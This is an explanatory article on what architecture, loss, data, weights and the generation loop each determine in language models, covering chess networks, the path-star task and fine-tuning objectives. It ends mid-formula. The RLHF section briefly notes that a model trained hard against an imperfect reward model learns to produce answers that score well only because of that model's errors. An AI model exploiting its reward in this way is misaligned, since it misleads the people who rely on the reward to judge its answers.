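# Architecture and training objective in language models: what fine-tuning changes

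## What the architecture, the loss function and the generation loop each determine

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way.

Engineers build a language model by choosing an architecture, the fixed layout of a neural network, and then training the network. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well by a chosen measure on a chosen set of data. The architecture determines the form of the outputs. The measure and the data make up the training objective, which determines which of the many functions possible under that architecture the finished model computes. People often confuse the architecture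 with the objective, partly because the phrase "next-token prediction" fits both. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new objective, so it changes what the training rewards but keeps the same network and output format.

### Tokens, weights and the transformer

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its index in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) compares ways to split the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and splitting it into words gives 7. Character tokens make sequences very long, while word tokens require a huge vocabulary and can't represent new words. Current models therefore use common words, fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters, which make it possible to spell any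 word. Their vocabularies are still large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models that anyone can download.

Most language models use the decoder-only transformer, a network that maps a text to a probability for every possible next token. Each token's index selects a vector (a list of numbers) from a table, and the network adds a vector for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes a weighted average of information from other positions into each position's vector, and a small sub-network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, another table converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add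 up to 1.

The entries of all these tables are the model's weights. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights.

A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the output at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. A single pass over a ten-token text therefore gives ten sets of probabilities, one for the token that follows the first token, one for the token that follows the first two, and so on.

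All of this holds whatever the weights are. A transformer with random weights still returns a valid probability for each of its 201,088 tokens, but the probabilities are useless. The architecture does limit which functions the weights can express, though it leaves an enormous number of them possible. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with public data, code and intermediate versions, in which three out of every four layers can look back over only 4,096 tokens.

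### The generation loop

The transformer writes nothing by itself. Phuong and Hutter set out the writing as a separate procedure that calls the network repeatedly:

1. Run the network on the text so far and take the probabilities *p* at the last position.
2. Draw one token at random, with chances proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/τ.
3. Append that token to the text and return to step 1.

The temperature, τ, is a setting of the autoregressive generation loop, not one of the network's weights. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. With τ = 1, the loop samples them at exactly those rates. With τ = 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the likelier token's share to about 0.94. As τ approaches zero, the loop almost always picks the likeliest token, and repeated runs on the same prompt give the same text. The same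 network's output can therefore look repetitive or erratic depending on the temperature.

### The loss function

During training, a loss function measures how good the model's probabilities are. The usual one for text is cross-entropy, which at each position equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

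Suppose the training text continues with the two tokens "apple" and "pie". The model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and, after "apple", gives "pie" 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for "apple" plus 1.39 for "pie", or 2.08 in all. If training raises the probability of "pie" to 0.5, the total falls to 1.39. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) works through an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of 10.37 per token. Training computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the data.

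It is tempting to think that the loss pushes the model to bet everything on the likeliest token. It doesn't. Take a context that occurs ten times in the data, seven times before "pie" and three times before "tart", and let the model give "pie" the probability *q* and "tart" the remainder. The average loss over the ten cases is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The average loss is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.61 at *q* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so the minimum is at exactly *q* = 0.7, the frequency of "pie" in the data. At *q* = 1 the loss would be infinite, because the model would give the three "tart" examples zero probability.

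The result holds for any vocabulary. If token *i* follows the context with frequency *fᵢ* and the model gives it probability *qᵢ*, the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ *fᵢ* ln(*fᵢ*/*qᵢ*). This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every *qᵢ* equals *fᵢ*. Some fine-tuning objectives also use it for another purpose. The minimum loss is usually above zero (0.61 in the example) because the same context can be followed by different tokens.

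The phrase "frequency in the data" needs qualifying, because almost any passage of more than a few words occurs only once in a training set. For such a passage, the lowest possible training loss comes from memorising its single continuation. Developers want the model to learn the frequencies in the wider body of text from which the data came. Phuong and Hutter therefore treat the training texts as samples from an unknown distribution and ask for an estimate of it. A model can only make such an estimate by carrying something over from passages that resemble the present one, and the loss function does not determine what it carries over or how.

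During this kind of training, the loss is computed with the real text as the model's input, never tokens the model generated. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines this method under its standard name, teacher forcing. If the text reads "the quick brown fox jumps" and the model gives "dog" a higher probability than "fox" after "brown", the error adds to the loss, but the next prediction still starts from "the quick brown fox". Since the whole text is available from the start, and the mask hides later tokens from each position, the network can make every prediction in parallel. Olmo 3's pretraining used stretches of 8,192 tokens, so one pass scores 8,191 predictions.

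During generation, each token the loop draws becomes input for the next step, even if it is a mistake, because there is no real text to use instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, observe that people use "next-token prediction" for both the training procedure and the generation procedure, and they argue for distinguishing the two because they fail in different ways. A model may predict well at each step when the context is sound but go wrong once its own errors accumulate there. Training may also fail to produce a good predictor, in which case fixing the generation procedure will not help.

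### Five things to keep apart

A working language model depends on five things: the architecture, the loss function, the data, the trained weights and the generation loop. Everyday statements about language models tend to be about one or two of them.

| Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|
| "It gives a probability for every possible next token." | Architecture |
| "It can't use words that come later in the text." | Architecture (the mask) |
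| "It outputs one token at a time." | Generation loop |
| "Ask it twice and you get two different answers." | Generation loop (the temperature) |
| "It was trained to predict text." | Loss function and data |
| "It learned from web pages and computer code." | Data |
| "It puts 'Berlin' after 'The capital of Germany is'." | Trained weights |
| "It answers questions instead of continuing them." | Trained weights, usually as a result of fine-tuning |

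If a system's trained weights were replaced with random ones, it would still output one token at a time. Training with the same architecture and loss on French novels instead of Python programs would produce a different model, but it would still be true that the model "was trained to predict the next token."

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train an existing model on example answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the original training, and Patel describes the only difference as a much smaller and better data set. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes more, because it replaces the score for matching a given text with a reward for the model's own output. The generation loop, which teacher-forced training doesn't use, therefore has to run during training to produce the data.

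The sentence "it is a next-token predictor" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the output format, the loss or the loop. People still disagree about whether it fairly describes a fine-tuned model, and at least some of the disagreement arises because they have different meanings in mind.

### Any distribution over texts fits the format

The output format looks restrictive. A system that can only ever give probabilities for the next token seems bound to be short-sighted, and a fact from elementary probability shows why that inference is too quick. The chain rule breaks the probability of a whole text into next-token probabilities:

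P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For two tokens this is just P(*x*₁, *x*₂) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁).

A hypothetical machine prints two-word messages and always chooses the *second* word first. It picks "morning" with probability 0.6 and "night" with probability 0.4. It then chooses the first word. Before "morning", it picks "good" with probability 2/3 and "bad" with probability 1/3. Before "night", it picks "good" with probability 1/4 and "bad" with probability 3/4. The resulting probabilities are 0.4 for "good morning", 0.2 for "bad morning", 0.1 for "good night" and 0.3 for "bad night".

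A next-token predictor can reproduce this machine's output probabilities exactly while writing from left to right. The messages that begin with "good" have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the predictor gives "good" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After "good", it gives "morning" 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and "night" 0.2. After "bad", it gives "morning" 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "night" 0.6. The probability of "good morning" is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as the machine's, and the other three messages also match. A reader who sees only the printed messages therefore can't tell which system produced them.

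Bachmann and Nagarajan state the general version, that every distribution over sequences has a next-token predictor that generates it. The distribution can come from people who plan their last paragraph before their first, or from a program that solves equations. Minimising the cross-entropy loss summed over tokens maximises the probability of whole texts, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. In the earlier example, the probability of "apple pie" was 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and −ln 0.125 is 2.08, which is also the sum of the two losses.

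We can therefore infer very little about a system's internal computation from the fact that it outputs next-token probabilities. A table of word-pair counts outputs them using only the previous word. So does a system that, given "4,817 × 936 =", puts nearly all its probability on the first digits of the correct product. It could hardly do this for arbitrary numbers without something that amounts to multiplication.

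The chain rule guarantees only that a suitable predictor exists as a mathematical object. A particular transformer may be too small to express it, and training may fail to find it even when the transformer is large enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point against people who use the chain rule to defend current training methods, since the rule concerns expressive power rather than learning.

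### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in several stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned is called a base model. The later stages are usually called post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by training on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer, which is possible in mathematics or code.

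Ettinger and colleagues document a complete example, the training of the Olmo 3 models. The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully (a stage called "midtraining"), then on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. They then made two versions from the base model, a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which replies directly. Both went through SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RLVR. Training the larger Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training.

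Developers can choose the order of the later stages. Among the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference training, while Olmo 3 had preference training first. A third line of Olmo 3 models, RL-Zero, skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

"Sequential" has two meanings for language models. A model generates text one token after another, and developers train it one stage after another. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) represents the training stages as a nested expression, *M*_post[*M*_mid[*M*_pre[*M*_rand]]], in which the random weights are innermost and each stage encloses the one before.

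The architecture and the training objective are independent of each other. When the model writes, the generation loop runs the network once for each token, using one set of weights that every stage of training has altered. Confusing the architecture with the objective leads to the mistaken idea that a chatbot first predicts some text and a second component then turns it into a better answer.

### A base model and a question

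A base model shows the difference between the stages. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper installed one, GPT-2, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence instead of answering it, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire", and then wrote that this person was elected to Congress in 1887. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that text too, with an invented story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents.

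This behaviour is reasonable given the model's training objective. In ordinary prose, "who was the president in 1880" is often part of a clause about somebody, and tends to be followed by more about that person. Even a real question isn't reliably followed by its answer. Patel points out that a base model may respond to a question with more questions, because the training data contain lists of questions.

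GPT-2's continuation isn't an answer, and it is also false, for a different reason. Rutherford B. Hayes was president in 1880, and he did not resign. The model's age and size contributed a lot to the error, as Piper acknowledges by calling GPT-2 a very weak predictor. GPT-2 dates from 2019. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), its small version has 124 million weights, and the text collection on which Stanford researchers retrained it has about 9 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3.

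A much larger base model helps to separate the two faults. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with more than three thousand times as many weights as the small GPT-2, completing "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues that the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush and that John McCain was a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the correct name, and the effect of the training objective shows in what they generated after it. These are single outputs chosen for teaching, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

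Today's base models behave somewhat differently from GPT-2. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions with answers and worked examples of reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. Lambert notes that midtraining and better data mixtures are making base models more flexible. A recent base model may answer a question simply because it was trained on many questions with answers, using the same next-token loss as GPT-2.

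## Similar networks trained on different objectives

In chess, researchers can measure how a change in training affects a network instead of judging it from sample answers. A chess network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, much as a language model does for tokens. Researchers can count how often the network's preferred move matches the one a human player made, and how often the network wins.

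### Chess networks that imitate people and chess networks that win

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations before it picks a move. The network then trains on the resulting games, learning to predict which moves the search favoured and who won. The search plays better than the network alone, so each round of games gives the network stronger play to predict.

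In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained this network design on human games from the website Lichess instead. They made nine versions of the model, called Maia, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each version trained on 12 million games, which is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength when it trains on games against itself. On positions from new games, the best Maia matched 52.9% of human moves, the best Leela 46.0%, and Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, 41.1%.

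The 6.9-point gap between Maia and Leela doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Maia picks its move without search, and its input includes the last six moves by each player. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points, so search alone might account for the gap. Removing the earlier moves from its input lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

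The nine Maias make a better comparison because they share an architecture and a loss, use no search, and differ only in whose games they learned from. Each is most accurate on players near the rating band it was trained on. The versions for 1100 and 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, while the two most similar versions agree in 79%. Leela does not specialize by rating in this way. One version of intermediate strength matched about 40% of players' moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

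A later model, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with one network. It gives the moves people played a higher probability than the first Maia does, and the improvement is largest for blunders. A blunder is sometimes the correct prediction for Maia, whereas a network trained on strong play learns to avoid it. Weak moves are also more random than good ones, so even a perfect model of human play would have an accuracy well below 100%.

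*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one transformer design both to predict human moves and to play well. Maia-3, with 79 million weights, was trained on human games and matched 57.1% of moves on a standard test set, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. Leela-CF, with 191 million weights, was trained on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself with search. It reached an Elo rating of 2374 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. Elo measures playing strength, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

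Maia-3 and Leela-CF both trained by predicting moves and results from recorded games, but Maia-3 learned to predict what a person would play and Leela-CF what a strong search would play. They also differ in size, and only Maia-3 receives the players' ratings as input. Monroe and colleagues compared training on self-play games from transformers with training on games from convolutional networks, an older design that applies the same small filters across the whole board. In these early experiments, the kind of network that played the games made almost no difference to the trained network's strength, and how well the games were played mattered far more.

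Architecture had a large effect too. Without search, a convolutional Leela network of about the same size as Leela-CF reached 2096, 278 points lower. In a more controlled test, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks on the same self-play games and varied only how attention accounts for the squares' positions. Their new method, which adapts to the pieces on the board, gained 83 Elo points over the simplest one and also improved the prediction of human moves. The better architecture therefore improved results on either objective, but it did not determine whether a network was trained to play well or to predict human moves.

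### A path that next-token training fails to find

The two chess models were trained on different data. Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle, the path-star task, on which models go from complete failure to near-perfect success with a much smaller change to training.

The puzzle uses a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. The graph has *d* separate branches running outward from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the arrows, followed by the numbers of the centre and the goal, which lies at the end of one branch. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

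One example graph has two branches, 31→8→52→7 and 31→90→16→3. The model receives the arrows 52→7, 31→90, 16→3, 8→52, 31→8 and 90→16, with 31 as the centre and 7 as the goal. The correct answer is 31, 8, 52, 7. An easy way to find it is to start at the goal, follow the arrows backwards from 7 to 52 to 8 to 31, and then reverse the list.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such graphs, with new random numbers in each. Two were transformers, a small one trained from scratch (GPT-Mini) and a pretrained GPT-2 Large. The third, Mamba, has no attention and carries a running summary of the text forward. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the path 48% to 50% of the time with two branches, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten. Choosing a branch at random would have worked about as well.

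The failure comes from teacher forcing, in which the model's input during training includes the true answer so far. When the model predicts 52, its input already includes 8, so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at 8. The same lookup then gives 7, and neither step uses the goal. The lookup fails only for the first point after the centre, because two arrows leave 31.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To test for it, they gave the trained models a randomly chosen first point. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed that point's branch to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, wherever it led.

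The first point is hard to learn even in isolation, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain the difficulty. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first point, it scored 50.2% with two branches and 18.9% with five. Training on the rest of the path could have helped, because the model could learn one backward step from each point. But once the shortcut predicts those points, the model learns nothing more from them.

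The only remaining training signal is whether the result of a calculation with several steps is right or wrong. If the calculation has five steps and the model could learn any of ten operations for each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. Only the one with all five steps right does better than chance. Training makes small changes that each lower the loss a little, but a calculation with four correct steps has no lower loss than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove more generally that, under stated assumptions, learning from the first token alone takes time that grows at least as fast as |*C*|*ˡ*, where |*C*| is the number of candidate operations and *l* is the number of steps.

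They then changed the training in two ways. In the first, the model had to write the path backwards, as 7, 52, 8, 31. Each point now follows from the previous one by a lookup, including the points that used to require looking ahead. The second, "teacherless" training, kept the original order but replaced the true path in the input with copies of a dummy token. The model had to work out every point from the graph, because there was no previous point to look up. These are the percentages of new graphs solved with five branches of length five:

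| Training | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard next-token | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Next-token, path reversed | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| All tokens, true path withheld | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The reversed version still uses next-token cross-entropy and teacher forcing. Changing only the order of the target tokens took two unrelated architectures from chance to near-perfect accuracy, so the failure isn't a general inability of next-token predictors to produce the right path.

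Teacherless training had more mixed results. GPT-2 Large also solved graphs with ten branches, but the models trained from scratch mostly couldn't fit even their training examples, and no model solved graphs with two branches of length 20. GPT-2 Large is both bigger and pretrained, so we can't tell from the table which helped. Where teacherless training worked, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later points first, which is consistent with it learning to work back from the goal.

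Teacherless training also changes the generation loop, because the model needs the dummy tokens when it answers. With multi-token prediction, the model is trained to predict several upcoming tokens at each position but still generates text in the usual way. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer on a tiny star graph and finds that this objective leads the model to reason backwards from the goal. The paper attributes this to the training, since generation is unchanged.

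Not every such objective works equally well. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares six objectives on standard eight-layer transformers, with 300,000 training graphs. On graphs with five branches of length five, only the model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear scored perfectly. Multi-token prediction failed on these graphs even when the model predicted four tokens at once. The amount of training data available also affects such rankings. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the original limit of 200,000 graphs, and two rival methods do worse there than in earlier tests that generated new graphs for every batch.

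Fine-tuning can also use a different training objective without changing the final architecture. In *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that the Llama 3 tokenizer splits "ribonucleic acid" into five tokens, which a model ordinarily learns to predict one at a time. They added four temporary output layers to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to predict the second to fifth tokens ahead, and included those predictions in the fine-tuning loss at a low weight. They removed the extra layers after training, so the final network had the same layout and output format as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on tasks from coding to protein design. Earlier attempts to use multi-token prediction in fine-tuning had done no better than the ordinary method.

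### The dispute over why the task fails

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes transformers' failure on the path-star task to optimisation under the next-token objective, since they can learn the solution under a modified objective. Arvid Frydenlund, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has argued that how the task is posed matters at least as much.

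In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) began by reproducing the failure. A small transformer failed in all 11 training runs at each size, from two to five branches. He then kept the arrows of each branch together in the list and put the question before the graph. With the same network and loss, all 11 runs succeeded at every size. This version is easier because the model can find the start of a branch from its position in the list, but the result still shows that next-token training can teach a transformer to choose the right first point.

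For *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), he went back to fully shuffled arrows. He generated new graphs throughout training to rule out memorisation, and the original task remained unlearnable even with nine points. Several small changes to the training made it learnable on small graphs:

- The question names any point on the branch, not only the last one.
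- The training graphs have branches of different lengths.
- Random tokens or blanks replace some of the true path in the model's input.
- The training graphs are trees with extra forks, while the test graphs are still path-stars.

Frydenlund's explanation for all four is that each gives the model smaller versions of the problem. If the goal is next to the centre, the model needs no backward steps beyond finding it. Each point further out adds one step. The original task contains only the full-length problem, so training never rewards a partial method.

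The first two changes leave the Clever Hans shortcut available, yet the model still learns the task, so the shortcut can't be sufficient to cause the failure. In another experiment, Frydenlund had models list the two ends of each branch before answering. They identified the end points but mostly failed to pair them correctly, even when the order of the list already determined which branch to trace. He concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch from shuffled arrows, which doesn't require choosing between plans.

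Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the problem extends to tasks such as story writing, where an author may need to decide the resolution before writing the conflict. They argued for this but ran no experiments on stories. Frydenlund calls the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes remove the failure. However, none of his methods kept working as the graphs grew. The experiments show that the same architecture can learn either to guess or to solve the puzzle, depending on its training examples, even when the loss formula stays the same. They give little basis for predicting how a large model trained on varied text will plan.

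### Crossing architectures and objectives in text models

The main alternative to next-token prediction for text is to hide some tokens and train the model to fill them in. A transformer trained this way, called an encoder, usually has no mask on later positions, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. An encoder–decoder combines an encoder, which can use the whole input at every position, with a decoder, which writes the output from left to right. The objective and the attention mask tend to change together, so experimenters have to take care to separate them.

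In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained both decoder-only and encoder–decoder transformers on a mixture of three kinds of task: filling in short gaps in a text, filling in long or frequent gaps, and continuing a text from its beginning. Either architecture can therefore be trained on any of these objectives.

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) combined three architectures (a standard decoder, a decoder with full visibility of its input, and an encoder–decoder) with two objectives, next-token prediction and filling in masked text. The models had around 5 billion weights or more and trained on over 170 billion tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the standard decoder with next-token prediction did best on tasks it had not trained on. But after fine-tuning on many tasks with written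 instructions, the best models were those with full visibility of the input that had pretrained on masked text.

Wang and colleagues also converted models from one type to the other by changing the mask and training further, and the converted models performed well. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) found conversion less effective in *Seq vs Seq*. Their Ettin suite pairs encoders and decoders of 17 million to 1 billion weights, trained on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders were better at generating text. Further training on the other objective did not close the gap. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million weights beat a 1-billion-weight decoder that they had converted to the encoder's objective. The models in each pair differ in both mask and objective, so the comparison doesn't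 separate the effects of the two.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-weight transformer. In training, a random share of each text is hidden, anywhere from almost nothing to everything, and the model predicts all the hidden tokens at once. To answer a prompt, it starts with a fully masked reply and fills it in over several rounds. After supervised fine-tuning, it could follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the paper reports results competitive with Llama 3 8B. These abilities therefore don't depend on next-token training. But LLaDA changes the loss, the attention mask and the generation loop together, so a difference between it and an ordinary model can't be attributed to any one of them.

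Models of this type, called masked diffusion models, also do well on the path-star task. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an ordinary left-to-right model stays at 1/*d* accuracy, while masked diffusion models reach high accuracy. Their training is unstable, though, and the paper tracks eight runs that differ only in their random starting point. If the model has to complete its answer block by block, it again has to predict the first token of each block from the earlier text alone, and that prediction falls back to a guess.

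### What the architecture still limits

The architecture still limits what training can achieve, because its output format can leave out an option altogether. The Chessformer network scores moves in a table of 64 starting squares by 64 destination squares. This covers every chess move except promotion, where a pawn reaching the far side becomes another piece. A pawn that becomes a queen and one that becomes a knight travel between the same two squares, so no training could give them separate scores in the table. Monroe and colleagues therefore handle promotions separately.

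A transformer also does a limited amount of computation for each token, running the same layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a sum. The path-star task shows why the number of layers matters. Frydenlund worked out several methods a transformer could use to solve it. The simplest follow one arrow at a time and need at least one layer for each step, so a longer branch needs a deeper network. Another method doubles its reach each round by linking every point first to its neighbour, then to the point two steps away, then to the point four steps away. It crosses 16 steps in 4 rounds but needs extra space to store intermediate results. With either method, the number of layers limits how long a branch the transformer can handle. Writing out intermediate steps increases the total computation, because the generation loop runs the layers again for each new token.

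The mask on later positions imposes a different restriction: if the question comes after the graph, the network has to process all the arrows before it has any information about the goal. On graphs with four branches, with each branch's arrows kept together, Frydenlund's small transformer succeeded in 1 of 11 runs when the question came last and in all 11 when it came first. Shuffling the arrows adds another difficulty. Because information can only move forward through the text, the network needs one rule for an arrow that appears before the arrow it connects to and another for an arrow that appears after it. Frydenlund proved that a decoder-only transformer can express a complete solution despite the mask, although the mask makes that solution harder to learn. Frydenlund later found that the task became learnable on small graphs when each branch's arrows were listed in order, even with other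 branches mixed in.

Removing the mask isn't enough. Frydenlund trained two kinds of network without the mask, using the same fill-in method. One processed the question and answer together, while the other encoded the question separately, so its representation of the graph couldn't draw on the answer positions. With two branches, the first kind succeeded in every run and the second in 64% of runs. With three branches, the success rates fell to 45% and 9%.

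A network can only use what fits in its input. Text beyond a language model's maximum context length has no effect on the output, whatever the training objective. Designers of a chess network can choose how much of the game's history to include. Monroe and colleagues found that their network predicted human moves substantially better when it received the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Extending the history to 31 positions did not significantly improve the predictions further.

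## The objectives used in fine-tuning and what each one rewards

Developers mostly fine-tune models with four methods: SFT, RLHF, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR. It is easier to see what each one rewards by considering what a perfect learner would do. A perfect learner is a model with unlimited capacity and data that attains the best possible score, an ideal that real models fall short of.

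The formulas below are for a single prompt, *x*. The model being trained assigns each complete answer *y* a probability π(*y*), which by the chain rule is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a model viewed as choosing actions, which here are tokens. The model at the start of the fine-tuning stage assigns *y* the probability *p*₀(*y*).

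### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT applies the pretraining loss to example answers. For an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

−Σ ln π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁).

The sum usually covers only the answer. The model receives the prompt as input but is not trained to predict it, because it does not need to write users' questions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek-AI, gives the SFT objective in this form.

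An ideal SFT model would give each answer as often as the people who wrote its training examples would. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, those writers were among about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). If a tenth of their answers to a question contained a common mistake, the ideal model would make that mistake a tenth of the time. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use a similar case to argue for going beyond imitation. They say a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

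Even within SFT, the loss is an imperfect guide to what developers want. Ouyang and colleagues' models began getting worse at predicting held-out example answers after one pass through the data. The team trained for 16 passes because people's ratings of the models' answers kept improving with more training.

### RLHF and the InstructGPT objective

RLHF starts by turning human judgements into a number. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. The team then took a language model, removed the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and trained the network to output a single number instead, the reward *r*(*y*). The reward model therefore has a different output format from the model it helps to train.

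The reward model treats preferences as random. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the loss for each comparison is

−ln σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)).

If contractors prefer A to B three times in four, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. The preferences are those of a particular group of contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of the remaining fifth's preferences.

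In the next stage, the language model writes its own answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, and training maximises an objective with three terms:

E[*r*(*y*)] − β E[ln(π(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*))] + γ E[ln π(*pretraining text*)]

E means the average. The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers.

The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of *p*₀. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. In InstructGPT, *p*₀ is the SFT model rather than the base model. A model trained hard against an imperfect reward will learn to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors, so the penalty keeps answers close to the kind the reward model scores accurately.

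The third term, weighted by γ, is the ordinary next-token objective on pretraining text, so InstructGPT was still being trained to predict web text during its reinforcement learning stage. Ouyang and colleagues added the term because RLHF had made the model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and it greatly reduced these declines.

InstructGPT kept the GPT-3 architecture throughout. Contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

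### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without the pretraining term, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

The policy that maximises it has a simple formula:

π\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

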